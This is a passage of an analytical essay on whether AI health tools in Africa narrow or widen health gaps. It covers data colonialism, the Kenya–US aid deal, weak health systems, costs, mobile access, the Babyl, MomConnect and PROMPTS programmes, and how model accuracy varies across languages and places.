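Even a tool that works well for poor patients could leave its African users dependent on the foreign company that owns it. Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, compares large Western technology companies with colonial rulers. She argues that the companies gain influence by supplying software and networks that everyone comes to depend on, whereas colonial governments used force, and that the companies treat people's data as a raw material they can take freely. One of her examples is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images, a project the company presented as humanitarian aid.

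Birhane argues that imported technology may not fit local conditions. She cites a study which found that mammograms, though successful in rich countries, are not an effective way to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger, often already have advanced disease when they seek care, and have few treatments available, so examination by hand works better for them. The example does not involve AI, but an AI tool that reads mammograms would have the same problem.

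Birhane also claims that imports crowd out local products. She cites a figure that Nigeria imports 90% of its software, which leaves local firms making add-ons. The figure comes from an activist group's web page and is weak evidence about health software. She objects to the business model of the largest companies, not to AI or even Western AI, and she praises a tool that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed to spot disease in cassava plants.

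Critics use the terms "digital colonialism" and "data colonialism" for several complaints. According to *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, these include foreign researchers who use local data without giving credit, countries that lose control of data analysed abroad, and tools that recommend treatments patients cannot get locally. *Between the hype and harm*, a review of AI and marginalised people in sub-Saharan Africa, uses "data colonialism" to mean developing AI from poorer countries' health data without sharing the benefits fairly. Victor (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in global health*, adds that many African countries have weak infrastructure and inadequate rules for AI, which would make it harder for them to insist on better terms.

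Most of these complaints concern the gap between Africa and rich countries, but some of the experts whom Asiedu and colleagues interviewed also pointed to gaps within and between African countries. Of the 28 who answered, 16 thought the history of colonialism affects how former colonies use AI, 10 did not and 2 were unsure. One said colonial rulers in Zambia had favoured a few of its 72 tribes, and that new technology still spreads more easily where people had that head start in education. Another expected English-speaking Kenya and Nigeria to move faster than French-speaking Senegal and Ivory Coast, because most technology comes in English. A Ghanaian expert blamed poor leadership and corruption more than colonialism. The study did not test these opinions.

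### The dispute over health data in US aid

The argument about control became practical in December 2025, when Kenya signed a five-year health agreement with the United States. After dismantling USAID, the US government began offering aid through direct deals with other governments. It promised Kenya $1.6 billion, and Kenya agreed to raise its health spending by $850 million. By the end of October 2026, the United States had signed 36 such deals, 25 of them with African countries, according to *Kenya court declares $2.5bn US health deal unconstitutional* (2026).

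The deals also give US agencies access to digital health systems and disease outbreak databases, according to *America First, Africa Last?* (Sekalala, Lake and colleagues, 2026). Under a separate US template, countries would commit for up to 25 years to sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens within days of detecting them. The template did not guarantee those countries access to vaccines or treatments that companies later developed from the samples. The US government says it needs the information to protect against outbreaks and guide its spending. Kenyan officials told critics that only aggregated data would leave the country and that Kenyan law would prevail.

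Sekalala and colleagues call the result digital colonialism. They argue that health records and pathogen samples can be used to build AI tools and drugs, and that the patients who supplied them are unlikely to own the products or have reliable access to them. The four authors, two of whom work at the Kenyan human rights group KELIN, describe possible harms, such as insurers using predictions to turn people away. They do not report that anyone has yet trained an AI model on data from these agreements.

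Other governments have refused similar terms. Zimbabwe pulled out in February 2026 and Ghana declined to sign in April, according to *World Insights* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), an article by China's state news agency, which has an interest in showing US aid in a bad light. Arnold Kavaarpuo, the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, said the proposal would have given ten US bodies access to health data, and to the systems that organise it, without Ghana's prior approval. A Zimbabwean government spokesperson objected that the US offered no epidemiological data in return.

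Kenya's High Court suspended the agreement in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in October 2026. The High Court then struck the agreement down on 8 December 2026, as reported in ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). Justice Patricia Nyaundi noted that the deal allowed personal information to be shared in some circumstances, so the government's assurance about anonymised data was not enough. She also held that the government could not decide alone, without public oversight, to share health data with a foreign country. According to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), the court struck down the deal because the process leading to the agreements breached Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation and transparency. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether exchanging data for money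 was a bad bargain for Kenyan patients.

Refusing such a bargain can hurt the people whom critics want to protect. When the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension, its judges warned that blocking the programme could lead to the deaths of people who rely on it for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Patients who can afford private care would probably lose least. Similarly, if a country turns down a foreign AI tool that works without having a replacement, its wealthier citizens can still pay for the tool or see a doctor, while everyone else goes without.

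Foreign control widens health gaps only if losing data and bargaining power harms poor patients more than the money or the tool helps them. That could happen slowly if, for example, a company put local developers out of business with a free service and then started charging for it, or used African records to build a drug that few Africans can afford. Nobody has yet measured such harm from health AI, whereas a patient whose HIV treatment stops is in danger within months.

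Many critics accept AI tools but want to change the terms on which they are provided. Sekalala and colleagues want aid agreements to be public, require parliamentary approval and include binding promises to share benefits and technology. They cite H3Africa, a genetic research programme with rules centred on African ownership, as a partial model. Its money came largely from British and American funders, so a programme can accept foreign funding without giving up control.

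Others want African countries to build more of the technology themselves. Mutapi (2026), in *Africa's Health Algorithm*, urges them to invest in the skills and infrastructure to develop and regulate health AI, so that they do more than supply raw data. Think Global Health's *Using AI to Decolonize Health Care in Africa* presents African-led AI as a way to shift power away from foreign institutions, and cites Data Science Africa, a grassroots group that has trained people in machine learning since 2015. Bain and Njei also fear dependence, but conclude that African countries should spend more on AI, because those that don't will have to accept systems they can neither check nor change.

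## The case that the health system matters more than the tool

Optimists and critics both expect AI to change who gets good care, but others expect it to change little by itself, because a diagnosis helps only if the clinic can act on it. Knowing that a child has pneumonia doesn't help if the clinic has run out of antibiotics. The charities Living Goods and CARE made this argument in a November 2026 briefing. According to Nkosi (2026), in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI*, they wrote that stronger supervision, reliable medicine supplies and investment in staff would achieve more than AI in many places.

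According to WHO, health workers diagnose 62% of cases correctly and treat 40% of those in line with guidelines. If software made every diagnosis correct but the treatment rate stayed the same, the share of patients who get both a correct diagnosis and the right treatment would rise from about 25% to 40%. If every correctly diagnosed patient got the right treatment but diagnosis didn't improve, the share would rise to 62%. The figures don't show why treatment went wrong, however, and software that helps a nurse choose the right drug can't help if the drug is out of stock.

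### Deaths among people who reached care

The main evidence for this view is the estimate that about 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached care. Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) made this estimate in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, using 2016 data for 137 countries.

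They chose 61 conditions, from malaria to heart disease, and compared the death rate among people with each condition to the rate in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. After removing deaths that public health measures could have prevented, they were left with 8.6 million deaths a year that good care would have averted. They then used household surveys to estimate how many sick people had used health services. They attributed 5.0 million of these deaths (58%) to poor care and the other 3.6 million to people not using care.

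For chronic conditions such as diabetes, "reached care" usually means any visit to a health facility in the past year, so it includes a woman who went to a clinic with a cough and later died of undiagnosed diabetes. Kruk and colleagues also treat keeping patients in care as the health system's job. If a man dies after stopping treatment because he couldn't afford the bus fare, his death therefore counts as one from poor care, although distance and cost were the cause. Where surveys were missing, the researchers predicted use of care from factors such as income and the number of doctors. Poor care still caused more deaths than lack of care in every alternative calculation they tried.

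That is true of the 137 countries together, but for sub-Saharan Africa the study's regional figures add up to slightly more deaths among people who had not used care than among those who had.

| Region | Deaths that good care could have averted, 2016 | Share among people who had used care |
|---|---|---|
| Southern sub-Saharan Africa | 152,000 | 56% |
| Central sub-Saharan Africa | 274,000 | 52% |
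| Eastern sub-Saharan Africa | 721,000 | 48% |
| Western sub-Saharan Africa | 813,000 | 44% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa together | 1,960,000 | 48% |
| All 137 countries | 8,647,000 | 58% |

Access therefore matters more in sub-Saharan Africa than the 60% figure suggests. But improving access alone would prevent far fewer deaths than the table seems to show, because the researchers calculated how many people would have survived with care as good as in rich countries, which the nearest clinic may not offer.

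Suppose 1,000 people catch the same disease and 600 of them reach a local clinic. The disease kills 12% of people who get no care and 8% of those treated at the clinics, but would kill only 2% of those given excellent care. A chatbot that only persuades more people to visit the existing clinics could save at most 16 lives, by bringing in all of the other 400 people. Making the clinics excellent without bringing in anyone new would save 36. Doing both would save 76, which is 24 more than the two gains added together.

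The Indian government paid women to give birth in health facilities. Kruk and colleagues report that the programme increased facility births for more than 50 million women but did not improve the survival of mothers or newborns. Many of the women went to primary care centres whose staff could not handle complications. Thailand, Rwanda and Costa Rica expanded health insurance and improved the quality of care at the same time, and many more mothers and children survived.

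Supporters of AI can use the same estimate to argue for decision support, and Agweyu and colleagues cite it in their study of AI Consult. But the estimate doesn't separate deaths due to bad decisions from deaths due to missing drugs, staff or equipment, so it doesn't show how many deaths software could prevent. It also isn't broken down by wealth. If the clinics that serve poor people are most often short of medicine, better advice will help their patients least, and the gap between rich and poor will grow.

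### Building shared infrastructure first

Some people who hold this view still want AI, but they also want countries to build what it depends on. One is Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of PATH, a global health non-profit that helped launch the AI Consult trial. In the World Economic Forum's *Future-proofing AI in health* (2025), he warned that AI could become "an expensive distraction" without strong foundations. He wrote that fewer than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have dependable power.

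In PATH's *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails*, Mateen also argues that the spread of AI health tools depends on coding systems, tariffs and procurement. A coding system gives each disease, test and drug the same label in every clinic's software, so a tool made for one clinic can use the records of another. A tariff sets what an insurer pays for a service, and developers get no regular income from a tool that no tariff covers. A procurement route lets a health ministry buy a tool that has been shown to work. Without these, a developer has to start again with each new customer, however good the software is.

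Most of Nigeria's primary care facilities still use paper records, while digital records are concentrated in cities and private hospitals, according to THISDAY's *What Had to Exist Before AI Could Matter in African Healthcare* (2025). Software like AI Consult would have no digital records to work from in the facilities most Nigerians visit first. Until that changes, such tools will mainly help people who can pay for private care.

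Veronica Namaganda, who worked with digital health tools in Uganda for four years, argues in *The AI revolution in African healthcare* (2026) that countries should add AI only after they have hired staff, built clinics, and secured electricity, internet access and supply chains. She writes that more than 50,000 health facilities in rural Africa have no electricity supply, and that facilities without reliable power struggle to refrigerate vaccines or keep the lights on for procedures at night. Electricity would therefore be worth having even if AI turned out to be useless. Some of her other evidence is old, such as a 2011 figure that only 40% of health workers in rural Ghana and Tanzania had ever used a computer.

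Governments have been quicker to write policies than to build these foundations. Vital Strategies' *Foundations Futures* found that about a third of the countries it reviewed had a national AI policy, but many had patchy connections, incomplete health data and few staff with digital skills. It concludes that these gaps limit the use of AI more than any lack of algorithms. An assessment of digital health in 32 African countries, which Nkosi describes, found that the workforce was the weakest area. It also found that Kenya had moved up two phases in one year, which suggests that the gaps need not take decades to close.

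### What the same money would buy elsewhere

Another version of the argument is that governments and donors would do more good by spending their AI money on ordinary care. Horizon 1000, a programme the Gates Foundation and OpenAI are starting in Rwanda, has $50 million for 1,000 clinics by 2028, according to AJMC's *Gates Foundation, OpenAI Launch $50M AI Health Initiative in Africa* (2026). That is $50,000 per clinic, or about $16,700 a year over three years.

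The model behind AI Consult cost about four cents per patient. By comparison, home visits to mothers and newborns by community health workers in Malawi cost less than $2 each. Based on the running costs of 71 facilities, public primary care in Kenya cost between $9.30 and $47.20 per resident in 2018–19, depending on the sub-county.

| Use of $50,000 | Amount it buys |
|---|---|
| AI advice during consultations (model fees only) | 1.25 million consultations |
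| Home visits to mothers and newborns, at Malawian prices | More than 25,000 visits |
| Public primary care, at Kenyan prices | One year of care for about 1,100 to 5,400 people |

The four cents that make AI look like a bargain here pay only for advice. The clinic still needs someone to receive the advice and medicine to act on it. No primary care clinic sees 1.25 million patients in three years, so most of Horizon 1000's budget will have to go to things like equipment, training and technical support.

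These other costs can decide the comparison. Suppose a clinic sees 20,000 patients a year and AI advice prevents one treatment failure in every 1,000 visits. Over three years it would prevent 60 failures. Preventing each one would cost $40 in model fees alone, but $833 if the whole $50,000 is counted. The real benefit could be zero, since AI Consult did not significantly reduce treatment failure in its trial. According to Global Washington's *AI with Accountability*, Mateen says that fewer than a dozen large studies in poor settings have measured whether AI helps patients. He compares a health system to a machine that may not run better when one cog improves.

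The most obvious alternative is to hire staff. With $16,700 a year, a clinic could employ two more health workers if each cost less than about $8,300. A clinic with no clinician would gain far more from hiring one than from software that advises clinicians. But the money saved by cancelling Horizon 1000 would pay for staff at only some clinics and make little difference to the continent's shortage. Divided among the 943,000 trained African health workers who had no job in 2024, the programme's $50 million would give each a single payment of $53.

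The comparison is limited because its prices come from different countries and years, and none of them measures how much healthier people become or whether the poorest benefit. Part of the $50 million is technical support, which OpenAI can't simply turn into nurses' salaries. Equipment may also remain useful after 2028, whereas salaries have to be paid every year.

An average for "AI" also hides large differences between tools. Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health* roughly modelled several tools in late 2025, and its estimates of their cost-effectiveness varied more than a thousandfold. Much of the estimated benefit came from treating more patients, not from greater accuracy, and that benefit depends on clinicians' time being the main shortage. If a clinic has malaria drugs for 50 patients a week and software lets its nurse see 70 patients with malaria, 20 of them will go home without drugs.

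### The mobile health pilots of the 2010s

In the early 2010s, many health leaders and funders predicted that mobile phones would let African health systems skip straight from paper to digital, according to the World Health Expo's *Five strategic investments to reshape universal health coverage in Africa's digihealth landscape* (2025). Mobile money did spread quickly, most famously through Kenya's M-PESA, because customers wanted it and companies could profit from it, but digital health has had no comparable success.

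Uganda was one of the busiest test sites. Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights organisation CEHURD, describes projects that included a phone-based malaria test that needed no needle and a text-message service for checking whether a medicine was genuine. *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda*, a review of 48 articles, found that most of the country's projects showed only that an idea could work in one small setting and had no way to continue.

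In January 2012, Uganda's health ministry stopped all new electronic health projects that did not have its approval. It wanted to end uncoordinated pilots and set rules so that public and donor money would benefit the whole population, according to *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment*. A technology specialist at UNICEF Uganda welcomed the decision in ICTworks' *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, arguing that big aid organisations should stop budgeting for their own branded software. One reader replied that tighter control from the capital could help projects work together but also take power away from people working locally.

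The halt did not solve the problem for good, and Uganda later announced another moratorium on digital health pilots along with a new strategy. ICTworks doubted that it would work because the government had tried this before. Stopping new pilots doesn't fund the successful ones. Nkosi cites a warning in the Living Goods briefing that donors often fund pilots, while lasting services also need money for maintenance, training, user support and connections to other systems. A pilot that ends with its grant may help one district for two years without narrowing the national gap.

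The health non-profit Jhpiego has proposed nine stages between a prototype and routine public use. Developers would have to show effects on health, cost and equity, meet regulators' requirements and connect their tool to national information systems before a government bought it. The Global Fund, drawing on two decades of digital investments, advises countries in the World Economic Forum's *From pilots to scale* (2026) to connect AI to national data systems instead of buying standalone tools. But PATH's *AI and Public Health Dialogue Series Compendium* (2026) describes most AI health projects as fragmented, donor-driven pilots.

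### Tools for weak systems

The usual reply is that patients can't wait for a complete health system. A clinic that gets electricity in 2035 won't help someone who falls ill in 2027. The Tony Blair Institute's *The risk of standing still* argues that governments should weigh the risks of a new tool against the harm that existing care does, and introduce tools while they build infrastructure. This argument is most convincing for tools that depend little on the rest of the health system.

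Some developers are working on smaller AI models that could run on a health worker's own phone without large investments in infrastructure, according to Devex's *GenAI for global health*. Other projects take the equipment to the patient. In rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, researchers used AI-read chest X-rays to screen nearly 10,000 people for tuberculosis, according to Naidoo. Those who were ill still needed treatment from the ordinary health system.

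A weak health system can even make a tool more useful. Rethink Priorities estimates that fake and substandard malaria drugs may kill about 100,000 people a year in sub-Saharan Africa. The usual remedies, such as better national laboratories, need strong regulators and take a long time. The Nigerian-founded company RxAll sells a handheld scanner that lets a pharmacist check a drug in seconds by comparing its chemical composition with a library of more than 300 drugs. Text-message codes like those Uganda tried have been less successful elsewhere, because few people use them and counterfeiters can copy them.

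The scanner costs $6,000 plus $300 a month, or $16,800 over three years. A large city pharmacy can spread that over more customers than a village drug shop can, so the scanner may protect better-off patients first unless someone subsidises it. There are also few independent tests of the scanner.

AI can also repair parts of the health system itself. In Kenya, a tool that turns laboratory documents into digital records cut processing time from 90 days to one, according to the podcast *PATH's Bilal Mateen on the measurement problem stalling healthcare AI* (Chief AI Officer, 2025). Mateen complains that companies keep offering him software that advises clinicians instead of tools like this.

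## Whom phone-based services and telemedicine reach

Mobile broadband covers 92% of Africa's population, but only 28% use it on their own devices, according to GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators (*Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge*, 2026). GSMA calls the 8% without a signal the coverage gap, and the 64% who have a signal but don't use it the usage gap. A chatbot that works only online therefore misses most of the population, and new phone masts would help only the 8% outside coverage.

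The coverage gap fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. These figures imply that the share of people online on their own device still rose, from about 15% to 27%, but networks spread faster than usable phones did. Growth now looks slow. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa* (2026) puts the share at 28% for 2024, and *Digitalisation adoption lags in Africa* (Gibson, 2026) reports the same share for the end of 2025.

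Mobile internet use is lower in sub-Saharan Africa. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) puts it at 25% of people in 2024, ranging from 16% in Central Africa to almost 30% in Western Africa. A quarter of Central Africans still have no signal, so more masts would help there. In Eastern Africa, 72% of people have a signal but don't use mobile internet. On recent trends, GSMA expects this usage gap to take more than 30 years to close across sub-Saharan Africa.

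The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, estimates in *Measuring digital development* (2025) that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025. The region excludes the Arab countries, and the figure includes people who went online on a borrowed phone. GSMA finds that borrowers use the internet less often than phone owners and do fewer things online. A woman who shares her husband's phone may also not want to use it to ask about contraception or HIV.

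ITU revises its estimates as new surveys arrive, so comparing its reports doesn't give a reliable trend. Its estimate of internet use in low-income countries rose from 23% in the 2025 report to 32% in ITU (2026), but much of that increase may come from better data.

### Rural people and women

The largest gap is between urban and rural areas. In 2025, 55% of urban Africans and 21% of rural Africans used the internet, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. ITU estimates that 80% of rural Africans live within range of a 3G network or better. Out of every 100 rural Africans, then, roughly 21 are online, 59 have an adequate signal but stay offline, and 20 have no adequate signal. Missing networks explain only about a quarter of the cases in which rural people are offline.

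If the richest fifth of the hypothetical country described earlier lived in towns and the poorest fifth in rural areas, and the same percentages of unserved people took up a chatbot, the absolute gap in care would fall only from 40 percentage points to 38. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people without care are likely to be poorer than their neighbours and so less likely to be online.

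The gap between men and women is smaller, and it depends on what kind of phone a service requires. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) surveyed adults face to face in 14 countries and modelled the rest. Its "gender gap" is relative, so a gap of 26% means that women are 26% less likely than men to use mobile internet. The men's figures below are calculated from the women's figures and these gaps.

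| Adults in sub-Saharan Africa | Women | Men | Absolute gap | Ratio of men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own a mobile phone, 2017 | 61% | 72% | 11 points | 1.18 |
| Own a mobile phone, 2025 | 72% | 80% | 8 points | 1.11 |
| Use mobile internet, 2017 | 23% | 36% | 13 points | 1.56 |
| Use mobile internet, 2025 | 35% | 47% | 12 points | 1.35 |

These shares are higher than GSMA's 28% because they leave out children. The relative gap in mobile internet use shrank greatly between 2017 and 2025, but the absolute gap hardly changed. The number of women not using mobile internet rose from 211 million to 226 million because the population grew.

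A service that works on any phone could reach twice as many women as one that needs mobile internet, and it would reach women and men more equally. The choice matters most in rural areas, where the gender gap in mobile internet use is 34%, compared with 21% in towns (ITWeb 2026, reporting on the same GSMA study). Only 34% of women in the region own a smartphone. Women who own one use the internet in much the same way as men do, which suggests that not having a smartphone is a large part of the obstacle.

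### The price of a phone and of data

Worldwide, 68% of the people who have a mobile internet signal but don't use it own no phone, according to the affordability volume of GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). In 2024 the cheapest new phone that could go online cost about $54 in the median low- or middle-income country, or 16% of average monthly income. GSMA considers a phone affordable at 15% to 20% of monthly income, but someone who earns a quarter of the average would have to spend nearly two-thirds of a month's income on this one.

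The cheapest phones may also not be powerful enough to run a health app. As many as 60% of mobile internet users in sub-Saharan Africa used basic feature phones or older 3G smartphones in 2024. Gibson reports that most users across Africa had a 4G or 5G smartphone by the end of 2025, so phones are improving for people who are already online.

Taxes raise the price of handsets, and only nine of 54 African countries charge neither import duty nor a special tax on them. South Africa removed a 9% duty on cheaper smartphones in April 2025, and monthly sales of entry-level models rose from about 250,000 in March 2025 to 460,000 in February 2026. GSMA credits the tax cut, but its members profit from phone use, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Some buyers may also have put off buying in March until the duty ended, which would exaggerate the effect.

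Phone users also have to pay for data. ITU found that a basic plan with 2 gigabytes a month cost 4.2% of average income in Africa in 2024, more than double the international target of 2%. Someone earning a quarter of the average would spend about 17% of their income on the same plan. In the least developed countries, most of which are African, the median price of a mobile plan is 6.1% of average income in 2026, compared with 1.2% worldwide.

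In countries where data costs a larger share of income, fewer people use the internet and data use per subscription is lower (ITU, 2025). Part of this correlation reflects poverty, since the same price is a larger share of a smaller income. Yet the price affects which health services people can use. A text conversation with a chatbot needs very little data, but an hour of video can use several hundred megabytes. Video also needs a fast connection, and mobile speeds in low-income countries are 30% of those in rich ones, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025).

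More than one in ten health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity, and many others had unreliable power, according to a January 2023 report by WHO, the World Bank and two energy organisations. Health workers can charge a phone from a small solar panel, so a phone-based tool may keep working during power cuts that shut down a clinic's desktop computer and internet router.

### Babyl in Rwanda

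Patients could use Babyl, a telemedicine service that operated in Rwanda from 2016 to 2023, on a basic phone. It belonged to Babylon Health, a British company best known for its AI symptom checker. A patient dialled a short code, chose from a text menu and registered with a national identity number. A nurse then called to ask about the symptoms and decide how urgent they were, and a doctor phoned later if the patient needed one. Patients received prescriptions and laboratory requests as codes by text message, but still had to take the codes to a pharmacy or health centre.

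In 2020 Babylon signed a ten-year agreement with the Rwandan government to offer consultations to everyone over 12. Rwanda's community-based health insurance, which covers most of the population, paid for its members' consultations. The government pays the insurance premiums of the poorest households, so the arrangement removed much of the cost that usually keeps poor people from using private telemedicine.

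Babylon reported more than two million registrations for Babyl, its service in Rwanda, by late 2021, when the country had about 13 million people. Registrations overstate use, because people could register and never call. One patient could also have many consultations, so neither total shows how many patients Babyl treated, or how many of them were poor or lived far from a clinic. In low-income countries such as Rwanda, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, by ITU's 2026 estimate. People without a phone had to borrow one and stay near it until the nurse called back.

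AI did much less at Babyl than the reputation of its parent company, Babylon, suggested. For most of the time Babyl operated, nurses and doctors handled the calls without AI. At the end of 2021 Babylon introduced a triage tool adapted to Rwanda, which helped call-centre nurses choose questions and judge urgency, but patients still spoke to a person. Babyl is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it is good evidence that phone medicine can attract many users in a poor country.

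Babyl closed less than four years into the ten-year agreement because it depended on the Babylon group for money and software, and the group collapsed. Babylon earned most of its revenue from contracts with American health insurers and lost $221 million in 2022. After a rescue merger fell through in August 2023, its American business closed and its British one went into administration, a form of insolvency. Critics of foreign AI companies fear this kind of dependence, although here the company failed instead of exploiting its position. An agreement that gave Rwanda the right to take over the software and patient records, and money to run them, would have reduced the damage.

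### MomConnect and PROMPTS

South Africa's health ministry started MomConnect in 2014. A pregnant woman or a nurse registers the pregnancy from a phone at the clinic. The woman then gets free messages twice a week, matched to her stage of pregnancy and later to her baby's age, and can send questions to a helpdesk. In a 2018 *BMJ Global Health* paper on the first three years, Barron and colleagues reported that the programme operated in more than 95% of public health facilities and reached 63% of women attending a first antenatal appointment. Only 6% of users had sent the helpdesk a question.

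The difference between 63% and 6% matters for AI because people write the scheduled messages, and AI is mainly useful for answering questions. In 2019, Daniel and colleagues trained a model on 90,000 MomConnect questions to choose the right reply from 126 standard answers. It chose correctly 62% of the time, and the correct answer was among its top five choices 90% of the time. That is too inaccurate for the model to answer women on its own, but accurate enough to give a helpdesk worker a short list of replies. Current language models are far more capable, but they still can't help women who never send a question.

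MomConnect added WhatsApp in 2017, which allows longer messages and pictures and costs less to send, but requires a phone that can go online. If the programme keeps both channels, women with better phones get a better service.

PROMPTS, run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, also sends free text messages to pregnant women and new mothers, but AI has a larger role in it. A language model identifies the topic of each incoming question and flags possible emergencies so that helpdesk nurses see them first. Jacaranda has since built a Swahili LLM to draft replies.

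Vatsa, Chang and colleagues tested PROMPTS in a randomised trial, published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2025. They assigned 40 health facilities in eight Kenyan counties to offer PROMPTS or continue usual care. They recruited 6,139 pregnant women at these facilities and interviewed them by phone late in pregnancy and seven to eight weeks after birth. About 85% of the women in the PROMPTS group who answered the question said they had taken up the service.

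Women at the PROMPTS facilities did slightly better on five of six combined measures: knowledge, preparation for birth, routine visits, newborn care and the content of care after birth. The differences were between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.08 would move an average woman from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. A cheap service could still bring this small gain to millions of women. The women reported their own behaviour, and the trial was too small to detect effects on deaths or illness.

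The trial found no significant improvement in the sixth measure, whether women sought care for danger signs such as heavy bleeding. This is the outcome most closely related to the AI's purpose. But the trial compared the whole service with usual care, so it can't separate the effect of AI sorting from that of the messages, reminders and nurses.

Both programmes recruit women mainly at clinics, and the trial needed phone numbers to follow them up. Their results provide little evidence about women who never go for antenatal care or have no phone to use. A government could reach some of these women by asking community health workers to register them at home.

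### Chatbots and health workers' phones

A health chatbot that people use through WhatsApp or an app has a smaller possible audience than MomConnect's text messages did. In 2025 it could have reached at most about 35% of women and 47% of men in sub-Saharan Africa on their own phones, and only some of them would have wanted it. Developers often report how many users a chatbot has had or how many messages it has handled, but these totals don't show whether the users were farmers with no doctor nearby or office workers who wanted a second opinion.

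Young people are the most likely early users. In low-income countries, those aged 15 to 24 are 1.9 times as likely to be online as everyone else, according to ITU's 2025 report. A chatbot about contraception is therefore more likely to reach the people it is meant for than one about high blood pressure or diabetes, which mostly affect older people.

A tool that a health worker carries can help patients without phones, and it costs far less than buying each of them a phone. In a village with 200 women where smartphone ownership matches the regional average, 68 would have a smartphone and 132 would not. Buying those 132 women the cheapest internet phone would cost about $7,100, compared with $54 to buy one for the village's health worker. A phone powerful enough for AI would cost several times more than the cheapest one, but still much less than phones for all the women without one.

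A worker can also examine the patient, notice when the software has misunderstood her and act on its advice. But the patient gives up some privacy and can't ask questions at any hour. Community health workers are also scarce and unevenly spread. WHO's figures for 2022 imply that its African Region has about 850,000, or roughly one for every 1,400 people. If workers visit only villages near the road, a tool they carry will miss remote households, as a smartphone app does. A ministry can correct that by changing where it sends workers, but it has little control over who buys a smartphone.

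### Text, voice and offline software

Developers can lower the requirements for patients by avoiding the internet, but each way of doing so has a cost.

| Service | What the patient needs | Who is still left out | What the service gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Any phone, and the ability to read | People who have no phone or cannot read | Pictures and long explanations |
| Voice calls | Any phone | People who have no phone or cannot hear well | A written record to reread |
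| Online chatbot | Internet phone, data and a signal | Most adults in sub-Saharan Africa | Usually, a check by a clinician |
| Offline app | A fairly powerful smartphone | Most poor people | Quick updates and outside monitoring |
| Tool on a worker's phone | Contact with the worker | People no worker reaches | Some privacy, and access at any hour |

A standard text message holds 160 characters, which is enough for an appointment reminder but not for a careful explanation of a drug's side effects. The AI can still run on a distant server, as with PROMPTS, which uses a computer to sort the questions women send from basic phones. Text messages also stay on the phone, where a husband or parent can read them.

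Voice services help people who can't read, including many older rural women. The company Viamo has offered an AI assistant that people can phone and talk to without an internet connection. The software has to recognise the caller's speech over a poor line, and it may not understand her language well enough. Someone also has to pay for the call. If callers pay, the poorest will hang up first, so making calls free matters more for equity than improving the model.

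Offline software runs the model on the phone, so it works in villages without a signal and keeps what the patient says on the device. Whitehead (2026) argues for this approach across Nigeria in *Offline-First AI Is the Only Kind That Makes Sense for Nigerian Healthcare*, but the phone itself is a serious obstacle for patients. A fairly small language model with four billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 2 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. That is more than half of the 3.4 gigabytes that an average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries uses in a month, and cheap phones may lack the memory to run the model.

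Smaller models also tend to know less and make more mistakes than the large ones that run in data centres. Developers may never learn that an offline model gives a dangerous dose, and if they do, they can't correct it until the phone next connects. These problems are easier to manage on health workers' phones. A clinic can load the model over its own connection, then update it and review the workers' cases when they come in for supplies. For the roughly 20% of rural Africans without an adequate signal, such a phone may be the only practical way to get access to an AI tool before coverage improves.

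## Whether the tools work as well in African languages and populations

People who manage to access an AI tool may still get worse answers than other users. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time for nine users in ten, but only 65% of the time for the tenth, who writes in a less common language. A developer who checks only the 92% average won't notice how badly the tool serves the tenth user.

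### Why accuracy differs between groups

AI tools can work less well in African languages and populations partly because a model tends to make more mistakes on kinds of text, recordings or images that were rare in its training data. Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, and most of these have little or no digital text or speech to train a model on, according to *Natural Language Processing Technologies for Public Health in Africa*. Patients may also describe their symptoms in local expressions that were missing from the training data, and the model's advice may depend on tests or drugs that their clinic lacks.

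Another cause is that diseases are more common in some places than in others. Researchers usually describe a diagnostic tool by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose software that reads X-rays has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two districts each use it to screen 1,000 people.

| District | People with the disease | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
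|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease is common | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Disease is rare | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The software is equally good in both districts by the usual measures. But in the district where the disease is rare, 11 of every 12 people it flags are healthy, and they may have to pay for a trip to hospital to find that out. In the district where the disease is common, the software misses ten sick people instead of one. Developers can adjust how readily it flags patients if they know how common the disease is locally. Differences in how common a disease is can also favour African patients. Where tuberculosis is common, a positive result is more likely to be right than in a rich country.

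### African medicine in English

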